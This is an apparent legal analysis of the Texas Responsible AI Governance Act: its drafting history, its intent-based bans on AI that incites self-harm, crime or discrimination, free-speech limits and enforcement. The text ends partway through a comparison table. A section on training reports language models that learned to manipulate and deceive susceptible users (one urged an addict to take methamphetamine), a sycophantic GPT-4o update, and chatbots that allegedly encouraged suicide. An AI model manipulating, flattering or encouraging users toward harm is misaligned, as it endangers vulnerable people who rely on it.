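# The Texas ban on AI systems built to incite self-harm, crime or discrimination

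## What the Act is, where it came from and whom it covers

The *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*, or TRAIGA, bars people and companies from developing or deploying artificial intelligence (AI) systems with the deliberate aim of inciting or encouraging anyone to harm themselves, harm others or commit crimes. It also bars them from developing or deploying AI systems with the intent to discriminate unlawfully against a protected class, a group that civil rights law protects on grounds such as race, sex, age, religion or disability. The legislature passed the Act as House Bill 149, Governor Greg Abbott signed it on 22 June 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It now makes up chapters 551 to 554 of the state's Business and Commerce Code. According to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, Texas was the fourth US state to regulate AI across sectors, after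 California, Colorado and Utah.

Both bans use an intent standard, so liability depends on what the developer or deployer meant to bring about, and harm alone is not enough. The sponsor's first draft would have required companies to guard against unintended discrimination.

### From duties to prohibitions

State Representative Giovanni Capriglione, a Republican from Southlake who chaired the legislature's Innovation and Technology Caucus, sent that 41-page draft to interested parties in October 2024. According to Industry Insider's *State Legislator Reveals AI Regulation Bill Draft*, the caucus had asked for outside recommendations in January, and the draft followed one of them by confining most of its rules to "high-risk" systems. Capriglione's *Texas Responsible AI Governance Act* defined a high-risk system as one that makes or contributes to a "consequential decision", meaning a decision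 with a material legal or similar effect on a Texan's access to things such as a job, housing, insurance, health care, parole, food and water.

The draft imposed duties on every firm in the supply chain. A developer had to use reasonable care to protect consumers from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination, and had to give each deployer a written report on the system's limits, training data and risks. A distributor, meaning a firm that puts someone else's system on the market, had to withdraw any system that did not comply with the rules. Deployers had the most duties. They had to assign competent people to oversee the system's decisions and complete an impact assessment twice a year. They also had to notify the authorities and the affected consumers within ten days of learning that a system had discriminated or was likely to. The definition of algorithmic discrimination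 covered unlawful "differential treatment or impact", so a company could violate the draft through disparate impact, meaning that a practice neutral on its face led to a worse outcome for a protected group, whether or not anyone intended it. Consumers could also sue over the draft's prohibited uses, but only for a court declaration or an order to stop, not for damages.

Free-market groups objected before the session opened. In *Coalition Urges Texas Lawmakers Against Heavy-Handed Regulation Of AI*, a letter published by the think tank R Street Institute, 24 signatories told lawmakers that the draft copied California and Colorado and that its compliance costs would hurt small firms most. The draft exempted small businesses as the federal Small Business Administration defines them, which weakens the point about small firms. The signatories had a stronger case in calling the draft's open-source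 protections limited, since it exempted open-source developers only under certain conditions.

Capriglione filed a revised version, House Bill 1709, on 23 December 2024. Its text, which AGORA's archive of AI legislation holds as *Texas Responsible AI Governance Act* (2024), loosened the duties. Impact assessments became annual. A system now counted as high-risk only if it weighed more heavily in a decision than any other factor. Deployers had to report discrimination "as soon as practicable" instead of within ten days, and only once it had happened. The bill no longer provided for consumer lawsuits. But the maximum fine rose from $10,000 to $100,000 for an ordinary uncured violation, and from $100,000 to $200,000 for a prohibited use.

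Despite these concessions, the bill never reached a House committee, and technology companies called it too broad and burdensome, according to The Texas Tribune's *Texas lawmakers push to regulate AI in government and the tech industry*. Bloomberg Government's commentary *Overbroad Texas AI Bill Threatens Innovation and Economic Growth* (2025) described it as modelled on the European Union's AI Act and as the strictest set of state restrictions in the country. Bloomberg Government's *Texas Gov. Abbott Signs AI Measure to Prevent Potential Abuse* (2025) later reported that Republican colleagues also found the bill's language too restrictive, and traced that language to Colorado's law on high-risk systems.

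On 14 March 2025 Capriglione filed House Bill 149 to replace House Bill 1709. The new bill, the *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*, contained no high-risk category, no impact assessments and no duty on private companies to report discrimination. It kept a short list of prohibited uses and made most of them depend on intent. House Bill 1709, for example, would have banned any system "capable of producing" child sexual abuse material or unlawful sexual deepfakes, while House Bill 149 banned only systems built or deployed with the "sole intent" of producing or distributing them. The earlier ban on manipulation had covered a system's effects as well as its objective. House Bill 149 replaced it with two bans based on intent, one on inciting harm or crime and one on intentional deceptive trade practices. The House committee later dropped the second.

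The bill's scope widened as its duties shrank, though commentators have paid the wider scope less attention. Capriglione's first two versions would have imposed heavy duties on larger firms whose systems make important decisions about people. Dropping the high-risk category also removed the limits on who was covered, including the exemptions for small businesses and open-source developers. The final law applies to almost everyone who makes or deploys AI for Texans, but imposes very little on them.

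### Passage and signature

At the first hearing, on 26 March, Czerniawski (2025), an analyst at the free-market advocacy group Americans for Prosperity, thanked Capriglione for removing the "onerous" provisions but still asked the committee to reject the bill. He objected mainly to a section that would have stopped online platforms from using AI to remove or demote users for their political speech. He argued that it would conflict with *Moody v. NetChoice*, in which the Supreme Court recognised platforms' editorial discretion. This objection largely succeeded. On 22 April, according to Texas Legislature records, the House adopted an amendment that replaced the whole section with one sentence about systems built with the sole intent of impairing constitutional rights.

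By then the House committee had approved a rewritten bill, unanimously according to the Texas Civil Justice League (TCJL). The Texas Legislature's *Bill Analysis* records that the rewrite gave the Attorney General exclusive power to enforce the bans and ruled out a private right of action, so injured people could not sue under the law themselves. The rewrite also dropped the March text's right for consumers to appeal an AI system's decision and have the deployer explain it.

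LegiScan's *TX HB149* (2025) shows little opposition to the bill at first. The House gave it preliminary approval on 22 April by 137 votes to 10 and passed it the next day by 146 to 3. The Senate amended it and passed it 31 to 0 on 23 May. The House accepted the Senate's changes on 30 May by 121 to 17.

Supporters presented the bill as a compromise. Capriglione told NY1 (2025) that it had been "a delicate balancing act" between innovation and the risks of AI. David Dunmoyer of the Texas Public Policy Foundation, a research institute in Austin, told The Texas Tribune that it was meant to create "an environment of compliance rather than punishment". Kevin Welch, president of the digital-rights group EFF-Austin, liked that it focused on real harms rather than science-fiction ones, but doubted that it would protect anyone unless citizens could sue.

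Most of the opposition on record came from critics who thought the bill regulated too much. Representative Brian Harrison, a Republican from Midlothian, called it "hyper regulatory" and warned that it would put the country at a disadvantage against China. Texas Policy Research, a group that favours limited government, recommended voting against the bill unless lawmakers amended it substantially. While the bill was in the Senate, the group's *Texas Lawmakers Tackle AI* argued that even the reduced version went too far because it would cost over $25 million in two years, add 20 state employees and expose small businesses and open-source developers to investigative demands and "unclear ethical mandates".

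The cost objection was sound. The official estimate in McGinty's (2025) *Fiscal Note, 89th Legislative Regular Session* put the net cost at about $24.9 million through August 2027. The complaint about small firms also had a basis in the text, which lacked exemptions for them. The "ethical mandates" are harder to find. The bill created an advisory Texas Artificial Intelligence Council, but the version that the House committee approved already barred the council from adopting binding rules. Texas Policy Research returned to the subject in 2026 with *National AI Report Raises Concerns About Texas HB 149*, which cited a national report that criticises state AI laws for, among other things, new reporting obligations. That criticism would have applied to House Bill 1709, but the enacted law requires no regular reports from private companies unless they join the state's voluntary testing programme.

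R Street and other free-market groups urged Abbott to veto the bill. He signed it, with a message that did not defend the bans. Congress was then considering a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing AI laws for ten years, under threat of losing federal funds. Texas had $3.3 billion in broadband money at stake, according to Industry Insider. In the message, filed with the Texas Legislature's text, Abbott wrote that he was signing the bill "because it is unclear what federal law may ultimately say." If federal law did prohibit state enforcement, he would instruct executive agencies to ensure that Texas kept its funding. The US Senate later removed the moratorium, according to Texas Scorecard.

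### Whom the Act covers

The Act defines an AI system broadly, as any machine-based system that, for any explicit or implicit objective, infers from its inputs how to generate outputs that can influence physical or virtual environments. These outputs include content, decisions, predictions and recommendations, so the definition covers chatbots, credit-scoring models and film recommenders. Lawmakers broadened the definition late in the process, as the House committee's version had covered only machine learning and related technology.

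Under the Act, anyone who builds an AI system counts as a developer if the system is sold, leased or supplied in any other way in Texas. The definition also mentions systems that are "given", which brings in free products. A deployer is a person who deploys an AI system for use in the state. Neither definition requires a business presence in Texas, a condition that was in the March bill until the committee removed it.

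A separate section on territorial reach applies the Act to anyone who does business or advertises in Texas, produces a product or service that Texas residents use, or develops or deploys an AI system in the state. A company in California or France with no Texas office is therefore covered if Texas residents use its chatbot.

"Consumer" is a narrower term, meaning a Texas resident acting only in an individual or household context, which excludes people acting in a commercial or employment context. The two bans are broader, protecting any "person" from incitement and any protected class from discrimination. A job applicant whom an employer deliberately screens out by race falls within the discrimination ban. But the applicant is probably not a consumer, and the Act describes its online complaint system as a channel for consumers.

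Chapter 552 contains the bans on incitement and discrimination, along with several other rules. Government agencies must tell consumers when they are dealing with an AI system, and health care providers must tell patients when they use one in treatment. Governmental entities may not use AI for social scoring (rating people by their behaviour or characteristics in ways that lead to unjustified treatment) or to identify individuals from biometric data or scraped images where that would infringe their rights. Nobody may build a system with the sole intent of impairing constitutional rights or of producing child sexual abuse material or unlawful sexual deepfakes. The chapter bans intentionally developing or distributing a chatbot that describes sexual conduct while posing as a child. It also overrides city and county rules on the use of AI.

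### Intended harm and the duty to prevent harm

Software that an employer buys to rank job applicants might learn from past hiring to mark down older candidates, without anyone at the company wanting this or checking for it. Under House Bill 1709, if the ranking was the main factor in hiring, a larger employer would have had to test for this risk every year and use reasonable care against it, so failing to check could itself have been the violation. Under the Act, the state has to show that the employer or the developer intended to discriminate unlawfully.

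The same difference arises when a chatbot tells a suicidal user to go ahead. Under a safety duty, a court would ask whether the company tested for such conversations and had a way to interrupt them. The intent standard instead requires the court to look at the company's purpose, and a company that only wanted an agreeable product did not intend anyone's death.

A duty also applies before anyone is hurt, and complying with it produces assessments and reports that a regulator can read. A ban on bad intent requires nothing of an honest company in advance and produces no such records. Much of its appeal to industry is that a firm acting in good faith knows it is complying and spends little to do so. But the ban doesn't cover carelessness, however serious.

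This fits poorly with the reasons lawmakers gave for acting. The House committee's analysis, and later the Senate Research Center's *Bill Analysis* (2025), justified the bill by pointing to AI systems that "may inadvertently compromise data privacy, perpetuate bias, or make erroneous decisions". Capriglione had already removed the duties that dealt with inadvertent harm. Some of the older wording survives in the Act. One of its stated purposes is to protect people from "known and reasonably foreseeable risks", and its enforcement provisions presume that a defendant "used reasonable care as required under this chapter", although nothing else in the chapter mentions reasonable care.

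## What the bans forbid and what it takes to prove intent

### The wording of the incitement ban

Section 552.052 of the Texas *Business and Commerce Code* forbids anyone to develop or deploy an AI system in a way that "intentionally aims to incite or encourage" people to physically harm themselves (including by suicide), harm someone else or engage in criminal activity.

Whether a company violates the ban depends on what it intended when it built or ran the system, so no one has to be harmed. A bot built to talk people into suicide violates the ban even if every user ignores it.

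The ban covers both developing and deploying a system. If one firm builds a model and another puts it into an app, each answers for its own aim. The Act does not settle when deployment ends. The Texas Legislature's March 2025 text defined "deploy" as "to put into effect or commercialize", but the House committee removed the definition. This matters if a company's intentions change after launch. If deployment happens once, only the company's aim on launch day counts, but if it continues for as long as the system runs, a later aim counts too. The Act sets a daily penalty for continued violations, which favours the view that deployment continues.

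"Intentionally aims" is nearly redundant, since aiming already implies intent. The March text had barred systems "intentionally developed or deployed to incite or encourage", so "intentionally" modified "developed or deployed". In the Act it modifies "aims", which makes it harder to argue that a company breaks the law by deliberately releasing a product with a known bad tendency.

"Encourage" is weaker than "incite" and could include mere approval or reassurance. The Act defines neither word. It also leaves some doubt about whether a company must want the user to act or only intend the encouragement. A prankster who builds a bot that tells every user to jump off a bridge, expecting nobody to obey, intends the encouragement but not the suicide. The wording could just about cover the prankster, but it more naturally describes someone who wants the act to happen.

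Self-harm has to be physical, but the clause on harming others has no such limit, so it might cover ruining someone's finances or reputation. The Texas *Penal Code* defines harm as "anything reasonably regarded as loss, disadvantage, or injury", which would include both if a court applied that definition here. The clause on "criminal activity" sets no minimum seriousness, so it would cover a bot designed to persuade protesters to block a road as well as one designed to recruit burglars.

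Sections 552.055 (constitutional rights) and 552.057 (child sexual abuse material and sexual deepfakes) require proof of "sole intent", a stricter test than the incitement ban's. Read literally, they don't apply to a developer who had any second purpose, so the maker of an app that undresses people in photographs could point to its swimwear try-on feature. The incitement ban lacks the word "sole", so for a developer who wanted to drive users to suicide, wanting to make money as well would be no defense. According to the Texas Legislature's analysis, the House committee's version required courts judging "sole intent" to consider marketing materials and terms of use. The Act omits that requirement but doesn't stop courts from considering them.

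### Whether knowledge is enough

The Act does not define intent, so it leaves open whether a company "intentionally aims" at a result it does not want but knows will follow.

Texas criminal law distinguishes intent from knowledge. Under section 6.03 of the Texas *Penal Code*, a person acts intentionally when their "conscious objective or desire" is to cause a result, and knowingly when they are aware that their conduct is "reasonably certain" to cause it. The code ranks intent above knowledge, so proof of knowledge alone does not satisfy a law that requires intent. A court could use these definitions as a guide to the Act but would not have to. They also apply to offences in other laws, but the Act's penalties are civil, and in the House committee's opinion House Bill 149 did not expressly create a criminal offence.

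Texas civil courts use a wider definition, under which a person also intends a result they believe is substantially certain to follow. That belief is hard to prove. In *Mo-Vac Service Company, Inc. v. Escobedo*, a 2020 Texas Supreme Court opinion by Chief Justice Hecht, a trucking company had worked a driver for 137 hours in eight days before he ran off the road and died. A manager swore that he had warned a superior that a driver was going to get killed, and that the superior replied, "we will cross that bridge when we come to it." The court held that this did not show intent. The company may have known of a statistical chance that overwork would injure some of its drivers, but intent required it to believe that its actions were substantially certain to cause a particular injury to a particular employee.

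Hecht contrasted this with an earlier case, *Rodriguez v. Naylor Industries*, in which the evidence of intent was enough for a trial. A supervisor had told a driver to keep driving a truck with bald, cracked tyres after one had blown out, and a second blowout overturned the truck.

The court's reasoning would suit an AI company well, because a firm with millions of users may be sure that its chatbot will encourage somebody's suicide this year without knowing whose. The analogy is imperfect, though, because the court was protecting the workers' compensation system, which gives injured employees guaranteed benefits in place of most lawsuits.

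The Texas Deceptive Trade Practices-Consumer Protection Act (DTPA), the state's general law against misleading consumers, is in the same code as the Act and has a definition of intent more useful to the state. It lets courts infer intention from "objective manifestations", or from a "flagrant disregard of prudent and fair business practices" so serious that the defendant should be treated as having acted intentionally. The Act has no similar provision. A defendant would argue that the legislature left it out deliberately, while the state could reply that judges routinely infer states of mind from circumstances without a statute authorizing them to.

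A court will probably require purpose, since it is hard to say that a company "aims" at an outcome it would rather have avoided. The state has one textual argument for a wider reading, since the Texas Legislature directed courts to construe the law broadly to protect people from "known and reasonably foreseeable risks". But a law's general statement of purpose seldom outweighs the specific words of a prohibition.

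### What went with the word "effect"

Capriglione's House Bill 1709 would have banned certain AI systems that used subliminal or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive" techniques. The ban applied whether distorting someone's behaviour in a material way was the system's "objective" or only its "effect". The distortion had to impair the person's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a choice they would not otherwise have made, and cause or be likely to cause significant harm. The wording is close to that of the European Union's ban on manipulative AI.

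With "effect" in the sentence, the state could have won without showing that the company wanted to distort anyone's behaviour. For example, a companion app might make users feel guilty for logging off because longer sessions bring in more money. If the guilt pushed a user into self-harm, the company could not have defended itself by saying that it only wanted longer sessions, but under the Act that defence would probably succeed.

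Even so, "effect" would not have covered every accident, because the bill still required a subliminal or purposefully manipulative technique. A neighbouring clause, which did not require such a technique, barred AI systems from using traits such as a person's age, disability or "specific social or economic situation" with the objective or effect of distorting the person's behaviour in a way reasonably likely to cause harm. That clause might have covered a chatbot that adapted itself to an isolated user and made them worse.

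House Bill 1709 also covered violations discovered after release. If a developer discovered that a high-risk system's outputs violated one of the bans, the deployer had to stop operating it as soon as technically feasible, and the Attorney General had to receive notice within ten days. These duties applied only to high-risk systems, so many general chatbots would have been exempt. The Act imposes no such duties for any system.

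The Act is wider than the earlier manipulation clause in one respect. The earlier clause required both a manipulative technique and probable harm, while the Act covers a bot that openly urges suicide, even if no one is likely to be harmed.

### The discrimination ban

Section 552.056 bars anyone from making or deploying an AI system with intent to "unlawfully discriminate" against a protected class. The discrimination must violate some other state or federal law, so the section does not outlaw any new kind of discrimination, but it does apply to more defendants. Civil rights laws mostly bind employers, landlords, lenders and others who deal with the public directly, while the Act also binds the software company that builds a discriminatory tool for them.

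Under the same section, a disparate impact "is not sufficient by itself" to demonstrate intent, so unequal results can still count as evidence. Federal courts already handle constitutional claims this way. In *Village of Arlington Heights v. Metropolitan Housing Development Corp.* (1977), a zoning dispute, the US Supreme Court let judges consider unequal effects alongside other evidence, such as the history of a decision and departures from normal procedure. But in *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979), it upheld a Massachusetts hiring preference for veterans that overwhelmingly favoured men, because the state had adopted it despite its effect on women, not because of that effect. If Texas courts borrow that test, the state will need to show more than a company's knowledge that its tool disadvantaged a protected group to prove intent.

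The section does not apply to an insurer providing insurance services if other statutes already regulate its unfair discrimination or unfair practices. This exemption also covers developers of the AI systems that insurers use, but it does not cover an insurer's own hiring. A federally insured bank counts as complying with the section if it complies with all federal and state banking laws. That provision is not limited to banking services, so it could also cover a bank's hiring, but it does not mention the bank's software suppliers.

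### Four invented cases

The Attorney General can look for evidence of intent with a civil investigative demand, a formal order to hand over information before any lawsuit. Most of the items the Texas Legislature listed for these demands are general, such as a "high-level description" of a system's purpose, and a company is unlikely to describe that purpose as incitement. The last item, which covers other relevant documents reasonably necessary to the investigation, is likely to matter more because it could include internal messages, where people tend to be franker.

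The ban fits the rare case in which someone builds a bot to urge suicide and advertises it on a forum for depressed people. The system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the user types anything) might tell the bot to attack users' reasons for living. That would be nearly conclusive evidence of intent, as would training examples chosen to reward such replies, or the advertisement itself.

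The state would have a far weaker case against a company whose general-purpose chatbot gradually came to agree, over weeks of conversation, that a user would be better off dead. The company's design documents probably describe a helpful assistant. Its system prompt may forbid self-harm content, and its training objective (the score the model is trained to raise) may be user satisfaction. All of this is evidence against intent, which the transcript alone would do little to prove.

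If the same company finds these conversations in its logs and changes nothing, the state can prove knowledge from log reviews, warnings by safety staff or the minutes of a meeting at which the company put off a fix. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a Florida lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, the plaintiff alleged that Google employees had raised concerns in 2021 about users reading too much meaning into a chatbot's text. According to Goldman's *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, the court found that this could support an inference that Google had "actual knowledge" of a defective product, though it was ruling only on whether the claim could go forward.

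The state loses the log case under the Penal Code's definitions, however, because knowing about a result is different from aiming at it. It probably loses under *Mo-Vac* too, unless the company knew that a particular user was in danger and did nothing to stop the conversation, much as the supervisor did nothing about the bald tyres. The company's reason for doing nothing could decide the outcome. Managers who shelved a fix because it was expensive only tolerated the encouragement. But if a memo shows that they kept the encouragement because users who received it stayed longer, they were using it to raise usage, and a court could reasonably treat a chosen means as an aim.

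A hiring tool that rejects older applicants at twice the rate of younger ones has a disparate impact, but the state cannot win on that alone. If the developer made the tool count applicants' birth years against them, or built it to favor "digital natives" at the client's request, a court could easily infer intent. A record showing that the developer saw the gap and turned down an equally accurate version without it would be weaker evidence, though it might be enough together with the difference in rejection rates. If the tool learned from past hiring and nobody measured the result, there would be no evidence of intent for the state to find. The employer may still face a disparate-impact claim under federal law, although courts disagree on whether job applicants can bring one over age.

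### How training produces encouragement that nobody sought

Training is known to cause drift like the general chatbot's. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll, Narang and colleagues (2024) trained language models to win the equivalent of a thumbs-up from simulated users, who wanted help with matters such as therapy, bookings and risky personal decisions. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else. One model urged a recovering addict to take methamphetamine to get through the working week. A company that intended that reply would be encouraging a crime, but the researchers had rewarded only approval. They had also chosen settings in which bad advice could win approval, so the experiment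 does not show how often this happens in commercial products.

At least one developer has unintentionally released a model that encouraged impulsive behaviour, a milder problem than incitement to self-harm or crime. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, after adding a training signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It withdrew the update within days. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company wrote that the model had been fuelling anger and "urging impulsive actions", among other things, "in ways that were not intended". Some of its expert testers had felt before release that the model was slightly off, but its formal evaluations and user trials looked good.

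Training that doesn't involve user approval can also produce harmful behavior. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan, Warncke and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. The fine-tuned model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time on a chosen set of ordinary questions, while the original model never did. It suggested a large dose of sleeping pills to a user who complained of boredom, although none of the training examples concerned self-harm.

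In all three cases, a court looking for bad intent under the Act would instead find an ordinary product decision or a research project. A ban that requires such intent therefore misses what is probably the usual way a chatbot comes to encourage harm.

Supporters of the intent standard can answer that no developer can foresee everything a chatbot will write. If one bad conversation among billions could bring a penalty, companies would probably stop their products from discussing suicide, drugs or crime at all, and people looking for help would lose out. Small developers, whom the Act does not exempt, would find the risk hardest to bear. These are good arguments against liability for every bad outcome, but they are much weaker against a rule on recklessness, which the Penal Code defines as consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk. A company knows what it is consciously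 disregarding, so such a rule would be nearly as clear as the present one and would also cover the company that ignores its logs.

### Free speech

The First Amendment gives the intent standard firmer support. In *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the US Supreme Court held that a state may punish advocacy of lawbreaking only when the speaker intends to produce imminent lawless action and is likely to succeed. The Texas ban requires intent, but it doesn't require that the harm be imminent or likely. If *Brandenburg* applies, the bot that urges protesters to block a road next month may have constitutional protection.

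Texas could use *United States v. Hansen* (2023) to defend the word "encourage". That case concerned a federal law that made it a crime to encourage or induce a non-citizen to enter or live in the country illegally. Read literally, the law could cover a family telling a grandmother without legal status to stay. The Supreme Court upheld it by reading "encourage" in its narrow criminal-law sense, as deliberately soliciting or assisting a particular unlawful act. A Texas court could read the Act the same way, and the intent standard would make that easier.

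This solution works poorly for suicide because suicide is not a crime. In *State v. Melchert-Dinkel* (2014), the case of a man who went online to urge depressed strangers to kill themselves, the Minnesota Supreme Court struck down the state's bans on encouraging and advising suicide but upheld its ban on assisting it. The decision does not bind Texas courts, but it suggests that even the clearest of the four cases could face a serious constitutional defence.

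The Texas Legislature anticipated some free-speech concerns in section 552.002, which bars courts from construing the chapter to impose a requirement that adversely affects anyone's rights, "including the right of free speech". Read literally, the section could nullify the incitement ban, since any rule against encouragement restricts some speech. A court would more likely use it to choose the narrower of two plausible readings of the ban.

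All of these limits assume that a chatbot's output is speech, and *Garcia* left that in doubt. Character Technologies argued that the First Amendment barred the claims against it, comparing its AI characters to the computer-controlled characters in video games, according to Akin's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025). In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the case proceed. She wrote that the companies had not explained why "words strung together by an LLM" (large language model) are speech, according to Claims Journal's *Court Says Google, AI Firm Must Face Mother’s Lawsuit Over Suicide* (2025). She decided only that she was "not prepared" to call the output speech "at this stage". She also allowed the company to assert its users' right to receive that output, according to the Free Speech Center.

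The users' right may prove more important than the company's. Branum, quoted in Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech*, warned that without protection for chatbot output, a government could dictate which views on gender or marriage chatbots may express. The free-speech group FIRE called Conway's analysis cursory in its *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, and AEI, a think tank, argued that chatbot output is speech and that rulings like this one would deter people from developing AI tools. The critics are right that the ruling gave little reasoning for so large a question. It is also a preliminary ruling by a trial judge in another state, and binds no court in Texas.

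It was still the only substantive ruling in a chatbot-harm case as of late October 2026, according to Moen's *ai chatbot lawsuits* (2026). The same argument is now before another federal court, in a suit by a woman who alleges that ChatGPT helped a gunman plan the attack that killed her husband, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. If courts decide that chatbot output is not speech, the First Amendment did not require Texas to limit its ban to intentional encouragement, and lawmakers could extend it to companies that act recklessly. Texas will have to defend even its current ban under the First Amendment if courts decide that the output is speech.

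## How the bans are enforced and what the sandbox can waive

### From complaint to lawsuit

Only the Attorney General can enforce the two bans. The chapter that contains them, the Texas Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Protection* (2025), has a bar on private lawsuits that extends to violations of "any other law". A family can still sue a chatbot company for negligence, but it probably cannot use a breach of the Act to support the claim.

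The Attorney General must run an online form where consumers can report violations, and may send a company a civil investigative demand after receiving a complaint. The Act does not provide for a demand without a complaint, so an investigator who reads in a newspaper about a bot that urges suicide has to wait for a consumer to report it. That requirement is easy to meet. The more important limit is that the demand goes to "the person reported". If a mother reports the app her son used, the text does not clearly let the office question the separate firm that built the model inside it.

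The office can ask about the system's purpose, the types of data used to train it, its inputs and outputs, and the metrics the company uses to judge its performance. It can also ask what limitations the company knows of, how the company monitors the system after launch, and for other relevant documents. The answers on limitations and monitoring could show what the company knew, but they would be weaker evidence of what it intended.

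The DTPA offers a way around these limits. In *Texas v. PFLAG Inc.*, the Texas Supreme Court upheld the Attorney General's power to issue investigative demands under that law, according to Kelley Drye's *AG Watch* (2026). In August 2025, before the Act took effect, the office sent such demands to several chatbot platforms it suspected of misleadingly marketing themselves as mental health tools, according to Sidley Austin's Texas chapter in Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026).

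If the Attorney General concludes that a company has violated the Act, the office must notify the company in writing and identify the provisions at issue. The company then has 60 days to avoid a lawsuit by curing the violation and sending a written statement that it has done so, has documented how, and has changed its internal policies as needed to prevent a repeat.

The Act does not define a cure or specify who decides whether one has worked. A company can easily cure a missing disclosure, but it is less clear how it would cure an intention. A company that built a bot to urge suicide could take it down, rewrite its policies and send in the statement. On a plain reading, that might end the matter even if the bot had been running for months. The penalty provisions do recognise "uncurable" violations, and one that had led to a death would be an obvious candidate, but courts must work out which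 violations qualify.

The state has to give notice and wait two months even when a violation can't be cured. The Act makes no exception for emergencies. Because the waiting period bars any "action" against the company, the state can't ask a court to order the system switched off during that time. It would need to use another law to stop the system sooner.

After the 60 days, the Attorney General can sue for penalties, an injunction, and the state's legal and investigative costs. A defendant who believes in good faith that it has done nothing wrong can ask for an expedited hearing. The bans also cover development, but the state cannot collect a penalty over a system that nobody has deployed, so a court order is the only remedy at that stage.

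### What a violation costs

A company that fails to cure a curable violation faces a penalty of $10,000 to $12,000, as does one that breaks a promise made in a cure statement. The penalty is $80,000 to $200,000 for an uncurable violation and $2,000 to $40,000 a day for a continued violation.

If a company leaves one curable violation in place for 30 days and a court adds the daily penalty to the basic one, the total would range from $70,000 ($10,000 plus 30 times $2,000) to $1,212,000 ($12,000 plus 30 times $40,000). The Act does not specify whether the two penalties add up this way, or whether the days run from launch, the notice or the end of the cure period.

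The Act also does not specify how to count violations. A bot built to encourage self-harm that held 1,000 conversations would cost its company at least $10 million if each conversation counted as a violation, but as little as $10,000, before daily penalties, if the system counted once. The wording favours counting systems, because the ban applies to developing or deploying a system, not to each reply. On that reading, only the daily penalty would be noticeable to a large company.

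Companies and professionals with a state licence can face further penalties. If a court finds a violation and the Attorney General recommends sanctions, the licensing agency can suspend or revoke the licence and impose a penalty of up to $100,000. That could be serious for a clinic or a lender, but a typical chatbot developer has no such licence.

### The defences

A defendant is not liable if another person uses its system in a way that the chapter prohibits. For example, a teenager might trick a general chatbot into writing messages that urge a classmate to kill himself. The defence adds little here, because the developer had no such aim and the state would lose anyway. Read literally, the defence might also protect a developer that built a bot to urge suicide and sold it to an app company with the same aim, since the developer could blame the buyer. A court would more likely read the defence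 as covering only the other person's misuse, so the developer would still be liable for building the bot with that aim.

A defendant also avoids liability if it "discovers a violation" through feedback, through testing, by following state agency guidelines or through an internal review. Testing includes red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. An internal review counts only if the company substantially complies with a recognised risk framework, such as the generative AI profile published by the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Following the NIST profile is not a defence by itself, because the company must also have discovered the violation through its review.

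The Texas defence does not require a company to fix the violation it discovers. By contrast, Colorado's 2024 law on high-risk systems offered a defence to a company that "discovers and cures" a violation. Read literally, the Texas defence would excuse a company that learned of a violation from a user's complaint and left the system running. A judge might well avoid that result, but only by adding a requirement that is not in the text.

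The defence also fits poorly with a ban that depends on intent. Testing can reveal that a chatbot encourages self-harm, but this violates the ban only if the company intended it, and a company would usually know its own intent before testing. The defence makes most sense in a large firm whose managers discover what one team has been building.

The Act's presumption of reasonable care also fits poorly with bans that depend on intent. In a negligence case, such a presumption would help the defendant by making the state prove carelessness. Under the bans, carelessness without bad intent is not a violation, and a company that builds a bot to urge suicide breaks the law however carefully it does so. A defendant could argue that the state must disprove reasonable care as well as prove intent, but a court would probably treat proof of intent as enough to rebut the presumption. The presumption might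 matter more in disputes over the chapter's disclosure rules for health care providers, which do not depend on intent.

### The record so far

No public case under the Act has come to light, and Chambers reported in May 2026 that the state had brought none. Axios' *Texas AG candidate unveils "AI audit" plan* (2026) reports that Attorney General Ken Paxton has sued Character.AI, but it does not connect that suit to the Act. His office may have used the Act privately, since the law does not require it to publish notices or cures. A company could have received a notice, changed its product and faced no further action.

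Within days of the Act taking effect, more than 40 House Democrats signed a letter asking Paxton to investigate Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, after users had prompted it to create sexualised images of women and minors (Hoodline, 2026). *Ken Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI* (Klibanoff, 2026) reported that by late October Texas had taken no action against Musk, who was funding Paxton's campaign for the US Senate. The Act would have been poorly suited to the case, because its ban on systems that produce such images requires "sole intent" and Grok plainly has other uses. But that does not explain why Paxton did not use the state's other laws against Musk, when he has used them against many of Musk's rivals.

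In June 2026 a lawyer who represents large technology companies told The Texas Tribune (2026) that the Act gave Paxton an additional tool. Paxton appears not to have used it in his largest AI case, which Texas filed against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in Collin County district court on 23 October 2026. The petition has one count under the DTPA and one under the Securing Children Online through Parental Empowerment (SCOPE) Act, a 2023 law on online services for minors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Texas Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over ChatGPT* (2026), which quotes from the petition.

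Some of the allegations resemble the wording of the incitement ban. Texas alleges that ChatGPT "promotes self-harm to users while falsely representing its safety", and according to Paxton's press release, vulnerable people "have been encouraged into suicide". The petition also describes a Texas teenager, Sam Nelson, who died in 2025 after ChatGPT allegedly told him he could safely combine kratom, a herbal drug, with Xanax.

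The state wants up to $10,000 for each DTPA violation and a court order keeping minors in Texas off ChatGPT. It also wants to stop OpenAI from releasing any new model to Texans until a court-approved evaluator has reviewed its safeguards. In *Texas sues OpenAI for deceiving consumers about safety* (Smalley, 2026), an OpenAI spokesperson says the company works with experts to reduce risks and wants policies that apply to the whole industry, "not just one company".

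The three laws set the state different tasks:

| | Incitement ban | DTPA | SCOPE Act |
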